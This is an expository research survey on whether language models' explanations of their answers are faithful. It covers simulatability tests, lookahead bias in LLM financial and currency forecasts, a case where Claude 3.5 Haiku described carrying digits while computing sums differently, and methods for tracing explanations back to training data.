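In every model family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from those of other models, even stronger ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's listed low pay, a junior post, age and education. The two models disagreed about a changed version of the case, in which the employee had more education and had been in the job longer. All five observers predicted a model's new answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

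Such cases were a small part of the total, though. Another model's explanation gave observers between 88% and 95% of the benefit, depending on the family. So the explanations helped mostly by giving a reasonable account of why anyone might choose that answer, and only the remaining 5% to 12% of the benefit was specific to the model.

### What the observer already knows

An example in Chen and colleagues' instructions for writing changed questions shows how such a test can go wrong. A model says that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The changed question asks whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The expected prediction is "yes", since a bill also weighs about a gram. But the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills, so a model that believed a bill weighed half a gram would answer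 "no" without contradicting its explanation. Mayne and colleagues cite a version of this example to argue that distant counterfactuals mainly test whether the observer and the model have the same knowledge of the world. In their experiments, the NSG fell as the changed cases moved further from the original.

Chen and colleagues knew about this difficulty but thought finding out all the model's relevant beliefs would take too long, so they told observers to follow the model's explanation wherever it applied, even if it was wrong, and to fill gaps with ordinary human knowledge. These instructions make the task well defined, but a wrong prediction may still reflect a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a fault in its explanation.

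The opposite error is crediting an explanation that the observer didn't need. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as observers and had them predict the labels that a text classifier would assign, for example to film reviews or short biographies. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so an observer who simply labelled every text correctly would have scored 50%. But observers given only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its answers. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, observers had the same average score whether they were given a misleading description of the classifier's "dentist" category or an apt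 one.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the observer has to learn from the explanations what each label means. Poché and colleagues showed that an "explanation" can then score well just by giving away the hidden name. They tried one that told the observer, in effect, that Class_0 was "surgeon". It conveyed nothing about how the classifier works, but it beat every genuine concept-based method. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning. Stronger observers might make better use of explanations, but they might also be better at solving the task without them.

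Mayne and colleagues compare an observer's predictions with and without the explanation, which controls for what the observer already knew. This comparison doesn't control for facts in the explanation, which may help the observer work out the right answer and so predict any competent model. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more cases in which the model errs, because knowing the right answer doesn't help there and the observer has to learn something about the model.

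### Which explanations help the observer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations that models wrote with explanations produced from outside the models. To produce the outside explanations, they used feature attribution, the approach behind LIME and SHAP, to find the most influential parts of each input. A fixed template then turned the results into words, such as a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5 mini as the observer.

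Chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Quoting the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, while quoting the most influential single words had almost no effect. Post-hoc explanations, the kind chatbot users usually get, added only 3 to 4 points. When another model rewrote the attribution results as a fluent sentence, the gain was about 2 points, so smooth prose is not a reliable sign that an explanation is informative.

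The success of chains of thought looks less impressive after a further test, in which Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by 18.2 on average, about three quarters as much. The reason can be seen in one example, in which a question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The observer at first predicted a date. After reading in the chain of thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, the observer correctly switched to predicting that the model would give no answer. That fact about the passage would help to predict any careful reader's answer.

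It may also explain why other studies found no such advantage. Mayne and colleagues reported that the short explanations in the Qwen 3 models' replies were more useful for predicting the models' behavior than their raw reasoning, which was over five times as long. Their cases had no passage to misread, so a long chain of thought contained fewer useful facts and more text that could obscure the deciding factor.

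Training can reward explanations for being predictive, but the gains so far are modest outside experiments with planted hints. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) improved an observer's accuracy at predicting the model's answers to general changed questions by about 2 percentage points. Most of this work uses models as observers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested people, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

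### Asking a model to change its own answer

A model can also write the changed question itself, by editing an input so that its own answer reverses. A model that can identify what its answer depends on should need only a small edit. If a model refuses loans to applicants who earn less than $30,000, raising an applicant's income from $28,000 to $31,000 reverses the answer and shows roughly where the threshold is. Raising it to $1 million also reverses the answer, but gives the user almost no information about the threshold.

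Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) that models had trouble making edits that were small but still reversed their answer, and that there was a trade-off between the two. By default, the models tended to make edits that reversed the answer trivially. They did not predict on their own how they would answer the edited version, and telling them to do so did not significantly improve their edits.

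The more recent *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* is more encouraging. It tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The share of edits that reversed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits generally stayed close to the original text. The models most often did best when their first answer was still in the conversation.

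But these tasks are easier than the loan example. Changing "a delightful film" to "a dreadful film" would reverse almost any reader's judgement, so a model can succeed by knowing how people write reviews. Giving the same edits to other models would help to distinguish this general knowledge from self-knowledge. If an edit reverses only the answer of the model that wrote it, the edit contains information about that particular model.

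### Whether the explanation is enough

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out something decisive. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, examined whether explanations are sufficient, meaning that they contain enough information to account for the model's output. Nguyen and colleagues measure this in four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
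2. Working from the explanation, the model writes other inputs to which the same explanation could apply.
3. The model answers each of these new inputs.
4. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one, taking into account how probable the model made each answer.

Suppose a model refuses a loan, and its explanation is that the applicant's income is "low for the sum requested". The model then invents ten applications that fit this description. If it refuses all ten, the explanation was sufficient as the model interprets it, but if it approves four of them, something else must have affected the original decision.

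The model writes the new inputs because whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which inputs count. "All birds can fly" is enough to account for a model's answers about eagles and sparrows, but not if the inputs also include penguins. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that if the model's output can vary while the explanation stays the same, the explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. Letting the model choose the range makes the test lenient, because it checks the explanation only against cases that the model itself generates.

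Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient, and their scores were only weakly related to the model's size or accuracy. This is compatible with the positive results of Mayne and colleagues, because an observer who learns one of three deciding factors will predict better than before, even if the other two remain hidden. Nguyen and colleagues also found that they could predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's activations, so the model's internal states contain some information about whether an explanation is complete, even though readers may not be able to tell from the explanation itself.

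### A good theory of oneself

All these tests compare a model's explanations with its later answers. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argued that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model's inner workings. Mayne and colleagues reply, in effect, that a faithful explanation should help people predict the model. That is reasonable, but failing this test is stronger evidence than passing it. An explanation that repeatedly leads observers to wrong predictions has probably misstated what the answer depends on, whereas one that leads them to correct predictions may still be a good theory that the model learned elsewhere.

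The advantage of a model's own explanations over another model's does not rule this out. In a summary of their work on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that models might be inspecting their own reasoning, or might simply have learned about themselves during training. Knowing what it tends to do helps a model plan long tasks, for instance. An even simpler possibility is that the explanation matches the answer because the same parameters produce both. A model that associates a short time in a job with quitting will tend to rely on that association when it answers and mention it when it explains, even if it has no record of how it reached the answer. Another model with different associations will write a less useful explanation.

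Suppose a model has learned from articles that chatbots prefer longer essays. Asked to choose between two essays, it picks the longer one and gives length as the reason. An observer predicts that it will choose the longer essay in the next ten pairs and is right every time. In the first pair, however, the model chose the longer essay because it came first, and it would have given the same reason whatever the cause. Its explanation comes from learned knowledge and correctly predicts the next ten choices, but it is an after-the-fact guess about the first. Swapping the order of the first two essays would expose the error, though nothing in the explanation would prompt the observer to try that.

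## Forecasting an event or remembering it

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million loan from a US government agency to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. The next day its shares traded up roughly 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients" and asked whether the news was good or bad for the share price in the short term. The model answered "good" with a confidence of 1.0 and explained that the loan "boosts prospects".

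If an investor had written that explanation on July 28, it would have been a prediction. But Llama's training data ran until December 2023, and by then the press had covered the surge at length. We can't tell from the explanation whether the model worked out what such a loan does for a company or had learned what the shares did next.

Lookahead bias is the error of crediting a model with forecasting an event whose outcome was in its training data. It mostly affects backtests, in which researchers ask a model to predict past events as if they had not happened yet. Backtests are popular because researchers can get thousands of results without waiting for events to happen.

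### How the outcome gets into the forecast

Training text contains both the original announcement and later articles about what happened, so a model learns the two together. Its forecast can reflect the 318% rise even if it never reproduces a sentence about it, because training can make favorable words more probable after "Kodak" and "loan". Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably prevent this. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which models often reproduced past economic figures almost verbatim, even when told to respect a historical date.

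They describe a contaminated forecast $\hat\mu_t$ as

$$\hat\mu_t = \mu(X_t) + \gamma L_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu(X_t)$ is the best forecast from the information available at the time, and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. $L_t$, between 0 and 1, is how much of this outcome the model has memorized, and $\gamma$ is how strongly memorized material affects its forecasts in general. The forecast misses the true outcome by $(1-\gamma L_t)\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$, so the error shrinks as contamination grows. A backtest therefore overstates the forecasting ability of a model that has memorized outcomes.

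### Asking about the date alone

Gao and colleagues measure $L_t$ with a second question that leaves out the news. It contains only the company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the shares closed up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Its Lookahead Propensity, or LAP, is the probability it gives to the first two answers together:

$$\mathrm{LAP} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

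For Kodak on July 29, 2020, Llama gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 without seeing any headline.

The researchers did this for 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. The model put nearly all the probability on "unknown" in about 42% of cases, and its LAP was at least 0.95 in about 23%. The yearly average LAP peaked at roughly 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic dominated financial news. For dates in 2024, after the cutoff, all 7,806 queries had a LAP below 0.0001.

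A high LAP means that the model commits to a direction. That direction was correlated with returns, which suggests that a high LAP is not just overconfidence. When the model gave "up" with certainty, the next-day return averaged about 0.26 percentage points higher than when it gave "unknown" with certainty. The effect came entirely from the half of the sample with higher LAP.

Even then, the model might not use what it remembers when it rates a headline. Gao and colleagues tested whether its ratings were more accurate on days it remembered. They scored "bad", "neutral" and "good" as −1, 0 and 1. A rating one step higher went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher where LAP was 0, and 0.30 points higher where LAP was 1. The difference was statistically significant (t = 3.64; a t-statistic above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance). A second task, forecasting companies' investment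 spending from their earnings calls, gave a weaker result in the same direction (t = 2.01).

These results are good evidence of contamination, but the pattern may have another cause. Days with heavy press coverage are easier to memorize, and they probably also have larger price movements. A model could therefore score better on the days it has memorized even if it based its predictions only on the headlines.

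### Before and after the cutoff

If memory inflates a model's accuracy, its accuracy should drop after the training cutoff. In the headline task, it rose. Each step up the scale was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher before the cutoff and 0.44 points higher in 2024. In the investment task, the figure fell from 0.55 to 0.23. Markets and samples differ between periods, so simply comparing accuracy can mislead in either direction.

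The 2024 result is still valuable because the model could not have memorized those returns, so it must have got something useful from the headlines. Gao and colleagues also point out that higher LAP no longer significantly improved accuracy after the cutoff. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because LAP was so close to zero everywhere in 2024 that there was almost no variation to estimate an effect from.

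### Models that stop at a given year

A more thorough remedy is to train a model that has never seen the outcome. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens of web text collected no later than its cutoff year. Training a model to follow instructions can also leak later knowledge, since present-day people or models usually write the examples. Yan and colleagues therefore built the examples from documents of the relevant year, using only words from the source document plus common connecting words.

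They then compared two ratings of each of 61,290 headlines. The lookahead-free rating $s^f$ came from a model whose data ended the year before the headline, and the biased rating $s^b$ came from the 2024 model. The regression was

$$r_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1 s^f_{i,t} + \beta_2\,(s^b_{i,t} - s^f_{i,t}) + \varepsilon_{i,t+1}$$

where $r_{i,t+1}$ is company $i$'s return on the next day, and $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_t$ absorb the average returns of each company and each day. Suppose the 2019 model rates the Kodak headline neutral and the 2024 model rates it good. The lookahead-free part is then 0 and the residual, $s^b - s^f$, is 1. If returns tend to be higher where the later model is more favorable than the earlier one, $\beta_2$ is positive.

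A one-standard-deviation increase in the residual went with a next-day return 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher (t = 10.65). For PIT-4B, a larger date-limited family from another group, the figure was 40.1 basis points. A third family, ChronoGPT, showed no significant effect, but its ratings predicted returns poorly anyway.

The coefficient $\beta_2$, which Yan and colleagues call a lookahead premium, doesn't measure memory alone. The two rating terms can be rewritten as $(\beta_1-\beta_2)s^f + \beta_2 s^b$, so $\beta_2$ is the weight on the later model's rating once the earlier rating is known. Two analysts who didn't know the outcome would also add information to each other's forecasts if they made different mistakes. A positive $\beta_2$ therefore shows that the later model has predictive information that the earlier one lacks, and memorized outcomes are one possible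 source. Yan and colleagues argue that better training data is an unlikely source, partly because every DatedGPT model learned from about the same amount of text. Running the regression on two models with the same early cutoff would help check this by showing how large $\beta_2$ gets without any lookahead.

On their own, the date-limited ratings predicted returns nearly as well as the biased ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with a return 28.3 basis points higher for the date-limited DatedGPT models and 33.0 basis points higher for the 2024 model. Much of what these models get from headlines evidently doesn't depend on knowing the outcome.

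The Kodak headline also illustrates a drawback of early cutoffs. Training data that ends in 2019 doesn't contain the word "Covid-19", which every investor knew by July 2020. The later model may interpret the headline better for that reason alone. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, notes a similar problem in its own evaluations. Claude Opus 5's training cutoff was closer to the test dates than those of some rivals, so it had learned more of the recent news and could search more precisely, even if it had learned none of the outcomes.

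A training cutoff also doesn't stop a model from guessing. When someone asked the 2024 DatedGPT model about Claude Code, a programming tool released in 2025, it made up a wrong answer.

Training a leading model again for every year would cost far too much. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, instead suppress later knowledge while a large model is writing. They train one small model on text to keep and another on text to forget, and adjust the large model's score for each possible next token:

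$$\hat\ell = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{keep}} - \ell_{\text{forget}})$$

A token that only the "forget" model favors becomes less likely. In one test, this adjustment significantly reduced how often Google's Gemma 3 27B suggested corporate takeovers it had memorized. But the method is fragile, because the adjustment can become noise if the small models use a different answer format from the large one.

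### Four tests on exchange rates

Researchers who use an ordinary commercial model can only look for signs of memory from outside the model. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, gave GPT-4o 174,820 economic data releases from 1996 to 2024. Each prompt contained the currency, the name of the indicator, and the actual, forecast and previous values, but no date. GPT-4o wrote a short analysis and said whether the currency should strengthen or weaken. For example, when Australia's trade surplus was 4.5 billion, below the forecast of 6.1 billion, GPT-4o explained that foreign buyers would need fewer Australian dollars and answered "weaken".

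A trading strategy based on these answers had a Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by volatility) above 0.7, which is high for a field where forecasts based on economic data have rarely beaten a random guess. Izadyar ran four tests to see whether memory could explain the result.

In the first, GPT-4o had to guess the year of each release. On average, it correctly dated 4.2% of a year's releases, barely more than the 3.4% expected from guessing at random among 29 years.

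The second compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended two years earlier, in September 2021. If memory mattered, the older model should have fallen behind after that date. The two models' currency ratings remained highly correlated, and a regression showed no significant divergence. But Izadyar acknowledges that two years is a short period for detecting small differences. The regression also compared average ratings, and memory could make GPT-4o's ratings more accurate without changing their average.

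Next, Izadyar asked GPT-4o for the correlation between a country's inflation or unemployment and its currency's return in the following month, repeating each question 1,000 times. The answers varied widely, and their averages did not match the true values.

In the last test, Izadyar built a "pure hindsight portfolio". GPT-4o had to say whether each currency had risen or fallen in each month, and the portfolio followed its answers. The portfolio reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, with its gains concentrated between 2008 and 2023, so GPT-4o remembered a good deal about exchange rates. But the original strategy's returns were negatively related to the hindsight portfolio's, and the original strategy's returns remained significant after Izadyar controlled for the hindsight portfolio.

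Izadyar concludes that the results reflect genuine reasoning. The tests do make it unlikely that GPT-4o recognized particular months and recalled what happened in them, but they are less able to detect hindsight about general rules. GPT-4o often explained that high inflation would lead the central bank to raise interest rates and so strengthen the currency. To support a link of this kind, Izadyar cites research from 2007, which an analyst in 1996 could not have read. The correlation test comes closest to addressing this problem, but a model can apply a rule without being able to state the correlation behind it.

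### Dating the reasons

All these methods examine the answer, whereas *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) examines the written reasons for it. The paper's program splits those reasons into single claims and searches for the earliest date each was publicly knowable. A claim counts as a leak if that date is later than the date from which the model is supposed to be forecasting.

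Some leaked claims matter more than others, so the program also estimates how much each one moves the forecast. It shows the model different subsets of the claims and records how the forecast changes. A claim's Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average change from adding that claim, over all the orders in which the claims could be added. With $\ell(c_i)$ equal to 1 for a leaked claim and 0 otherwise, the leakage rate is

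$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell(c_i)}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

Suppose a rationale about Kodak contained three claims: the government had made a loan, drug ingredients were scarce, and the shares then quadrupled. If their influence values were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively, only the last claim would leak, but it would account for half of the total influence.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on three tasks with Qwen3.5-35B, an open model. The table gives the leakage rate, then performance on a scale where 1 is perfect.

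| Task | Model told the date | Date-filtered web search added | Search plus checks on every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020 | 26.0%, 0.704 | 73.3%, 0.724 | 12.2%, 0.613 |
| Estimating basketball players' salaries | 58.5%, 0.635 | 61.7%, 0.889 | 12.8%, 0.695 |
| Forecasting US Supreme Court decisions | 11.7%, 0.815 | 32.5%, 0.835 | 5.9%, 0.818 |

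A random stock ranking would score about 0.5, so much of the model's apparent skill with pandemic-era stocks disappeared once the leaks were removed. The court forecasts hardly changed, presumably because earlier cases and legal texts already contained most of what the model needed.

The method's weakness is that it can only date what the model writes down. The explanation that a loan to make drug ingredients boosts Kodak's prospects would pass, because everything in it was known on July 28. Yet the same model was almost certain of the next day's rise from the date alone. *TEMPO* (2026) has the model attach a source date to each piece of evidence, and a second model corrects implausible dates, such as a company's full-year results dated before the year ended. It has a related gap because it counts claims without a date as clean, which the paper acknowledges may understate the leakage.

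### Questions without an answer yet

Choosing events after the training cutoff rules out memory, but a model can still find the outcome through web search. Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on 827 questions resolved after all three cutoffs. Even with search results filtered by date, leakage was between 16.7% and 18.5%, because web pages can carry wrong dates and their owners edit them later.

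If an event has not happened when the model answers, no training text or web page can contain the outcome. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) gives this as the reason its FutureEval contest resists contamination. In the contest, AI systems forecast current events, and Metaculus scores the forecasts once the results are known.

The best forecasting bots now score about as well as professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professionals. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 points therefore corresponds to probabilities that differ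 by about a quarter of one percent, such as 60% against 59.8%. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in a contest open to both people and bots, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Other live evidence supports this. In Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Lookahead bias cannot explain results on questions that were still open when the models answered, so it would be wrong to dismiss all forecasting by language models as memory.

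A live forecast can still depend on someone else's work. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. If a bot copies a market's 70% and then writes an economic analysis, the forecast's accuracy is not evidence for the analysis.

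### A correct forecast and its stated reasons

Even if Llama had been given the Kodak headline on the day it was published and had correctly forecast a further rise, the loan might not have been the basis for its forecast. The headline also contains the word "Triples", and a model that predicts that rising shares will keep rising would have answered "good" to almost any headline with that word. Removing the word and asking again would test this. Replacing "Kodak" with an invented company would test whether the name affected the answer.

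A stated reason also implies a second forecast. If the shares will rise because of the loan, then without the loan they should rise less or not at all. Forecasting contests rarely include such conditional questions, and a model that is good at ordinary questions may not be good at these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. The institute is preparing a new experiment.

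With the strongest systems, it may be unclear which model's reasons to test. The top system on ForecastBench, from the company Cassi AI, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyze their reasoning to produce the final number. Hindustan Times describes AI forecasters' ability to explain themselves as useful for persuading decision-makers. But the contests score only the probabilities, so a decision-maker persuaded by an explanation is relying on reasoning that has not been scored.

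## Explanations repeated from training data

A backtest can mislead because the model has already learned the outcome, and a model can also have learned the explanation it gives. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clear case when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When asked how it got that, it described the method most people learn at school, saying it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers found that the model had actually used a different method internally.

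### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer through the model's features, which are activation patterns that respond to a recognizable property, such as a number ending in 9. They found two paths running in parallel:

- Rough size: features for adding something near 57 led to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92.
- Last digit: features for a number ending in 9 led to one for adding a 6-ending number to a 9-ending number, and then to one for a sum ending in 5.

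The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough estimate supplies the tens digit, so the model doesn't need to carry.

The model's reply was partly right. It gets from 6 and 9 to a final 5 by something like looking up an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums, as many people do. But nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying. The researchers also traced the 95 in the conversation that included the follow-up question and found the same features, so the model had not switched methods there.

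Their tracing captures only some of the computation, and the model could be computing a carry in the rest. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared three successive training stages of Olmo 3, an open model, and looked for a carry inside the first and the last. Simple classifiers could detect the carry from the model's activations. But when Dalton replaced activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry, the model never gave the expected answer in 64 trials. A more selective swap worked in 1.6% of cases at the first stage and 12.5% at the last. The model may not use the carry information to determine the digits, or the swaps may have missed the place where it does.

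Other evidence suggests that models don't add the way schools teach. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and add by combining positions on it. The schoolbook method is also awkward for a language model because it starts with the ones, while a model that writes a long sum from left to right has to account for carries from digits it hasn't written yet. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models look only one digit ahead.

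### Why the method and the account differ

Training on the text "36 + 59 = 95" makes "95" more probable. The text doesn't include a method, so the model can learn any internal computation that produces the right number. If the text also includes a teacher's explanation, training makes the teacher's words more probable, and the model learns to write "carried the 1" however it adds internally. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the explanation and the computation don't match because the model learns to explain by simulating explanations in its training data and learns to add by a separate process. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports a similar split inside models, where a request to explain multiplication and a request to multiply 56 by 76 produce activations in different regions of the activation space.

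The model's reply is learned knowledge about addition. It is also an after-the-fact guess about this particular sum if the model would have given the same reply whichever path had produced the 95. When people wrote the text that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from, they had investigated the sinking of the *Titanic* but not how the model adds. Anthropic published its findings on that in March 2025, so a newer model may have learned about the two paths from articles and give them as its own method. It would then be repeating a more recent account, which might or might not be true of that model.

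Training text also contains many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings that a model can repeat. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious just as well as one that denies it. It also discusses experiments in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts partly reversed the effect. A model could produce these scores from learned associations between different aspects of anxiety, so they need not be reports of an inner state.

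*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a self-report counts as introspection only if the model's internal states or processes helped cause its content. The paper classifies one of its two examples as mimicry of human self-reports. It accepts the other, in which the model reasoned step by step about text it had just written, as introspection in a modest sense.

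### Searching for the same words

One way to find out whether an explanation came from training text is to search that text for it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those with the most unusual combinations of tokens, about one for every 20 tokens in the reply, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The index keeps the text in sorted order, like a dictionary, so a search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply. In one example, OLMo correctly solved a competition problem, and the tool found one line of the model's working, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, verbatim in the training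 data. A user who saw only the reply might have thought the model had worked out that line itself.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a model's output and a training document does not show that the document caused the output. The phrase "carried the 1" must appear in many arithmetic lessons, so finding it in one wouldn't show that the model learned it there.

A failed search is only weak evidence that an explanation wasn't repeated from training data, because OLMoTrace misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a rival method, since every new name interrupts the match. The search also requires the full training data, which is proprietary for many models.

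### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions get closer to the question of cause. They estimate how an output's probability would change if a particular document had been missing from training. Retraining a large model once for every document is out of the question, so the method works from gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's loss (its error on a given text). For a training document $z$ and an output $z'$, the score is

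$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta^*$ stands for the trained parameters. The gradient on the right describes how learning from $z$ moves the parameters. $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse corrects for the fact that some parameters are easier to move than others. The gradient on the left describes how the movement affects the output. A high score means that learning from the document should have made the output more probable.

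Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. They found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, compared with 7.4% and 0% of the mathematical questions.

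The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included the formula or code for it on 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and on all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides supporting evidence from training, where models that first trained on procedurally generated data later did better on two tests of commonsense reasoning.

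Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the training data, about 2.5 billion tokens, so they may have missed rare documents containing the mathematical answers. They consider this unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in the sample, but not in the highest-ranked documents.

These results show where the models' written working came from, but not whether it describes what happened inside them. Lessons on carrying would probably rank just as highly for Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account as for the same account from a model that really carried the 1.

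### Checking the methods against known sources

Newer studies suggest being careful with influence scores. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences. Up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the target for one construction. For facts, the highest share was 35% with one collection of training text and 26% with Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France.

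This may partly reflect how models learn facts. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-documented facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The contrast between learning facts from documents that state them and learning methods from many examples is therefore less sharp than the earlier study suggests.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each one from. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, one leading method went from recovering about 90% of the correct documents to recovering below 10%. EK-FAC, which Ruis and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%. Ordinary word matching did well throughout. *DATE-LM* (2025) found the opposite ranking after altering the facts so that shared wording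 no longer identified the source, so the comparison depends heavily on the test.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Compared with an alternative based on the odds $p/(1-p)$, its gradient is smaller by a factor of $1-p$:

$$\nabla_\theta\left(-\log p\right) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

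If the model is 99% sure of a token, that token counts only a hundredth as much, even if it states the fact. Using the alternative and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. The carrying method is probably a hard case for the usual approach, because so many lessons repeat it that a model can predict the wording with near certainty.

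Researchers can also trace a part of the model, rather than its output, back to training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) did this for induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. In models with up to 160 million parameters, removing the most influential training samples (at most 10% of the total) delayed the heads' development, while removing the same number of random samples did not. The heads eventually formed anyway, so they depended on the training data as a whole. In principle, researchers could use this approach to investigate where Claude's rough-size path came from, separately from where Claude learned to talk about carrying.

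### Recall, method or standard account

A model may have learned a piece of text word for word, a general method for solving a type of problem, or a standard account of how people solve such problems. One exchange can involve all three, and an observer needs a different check for each.

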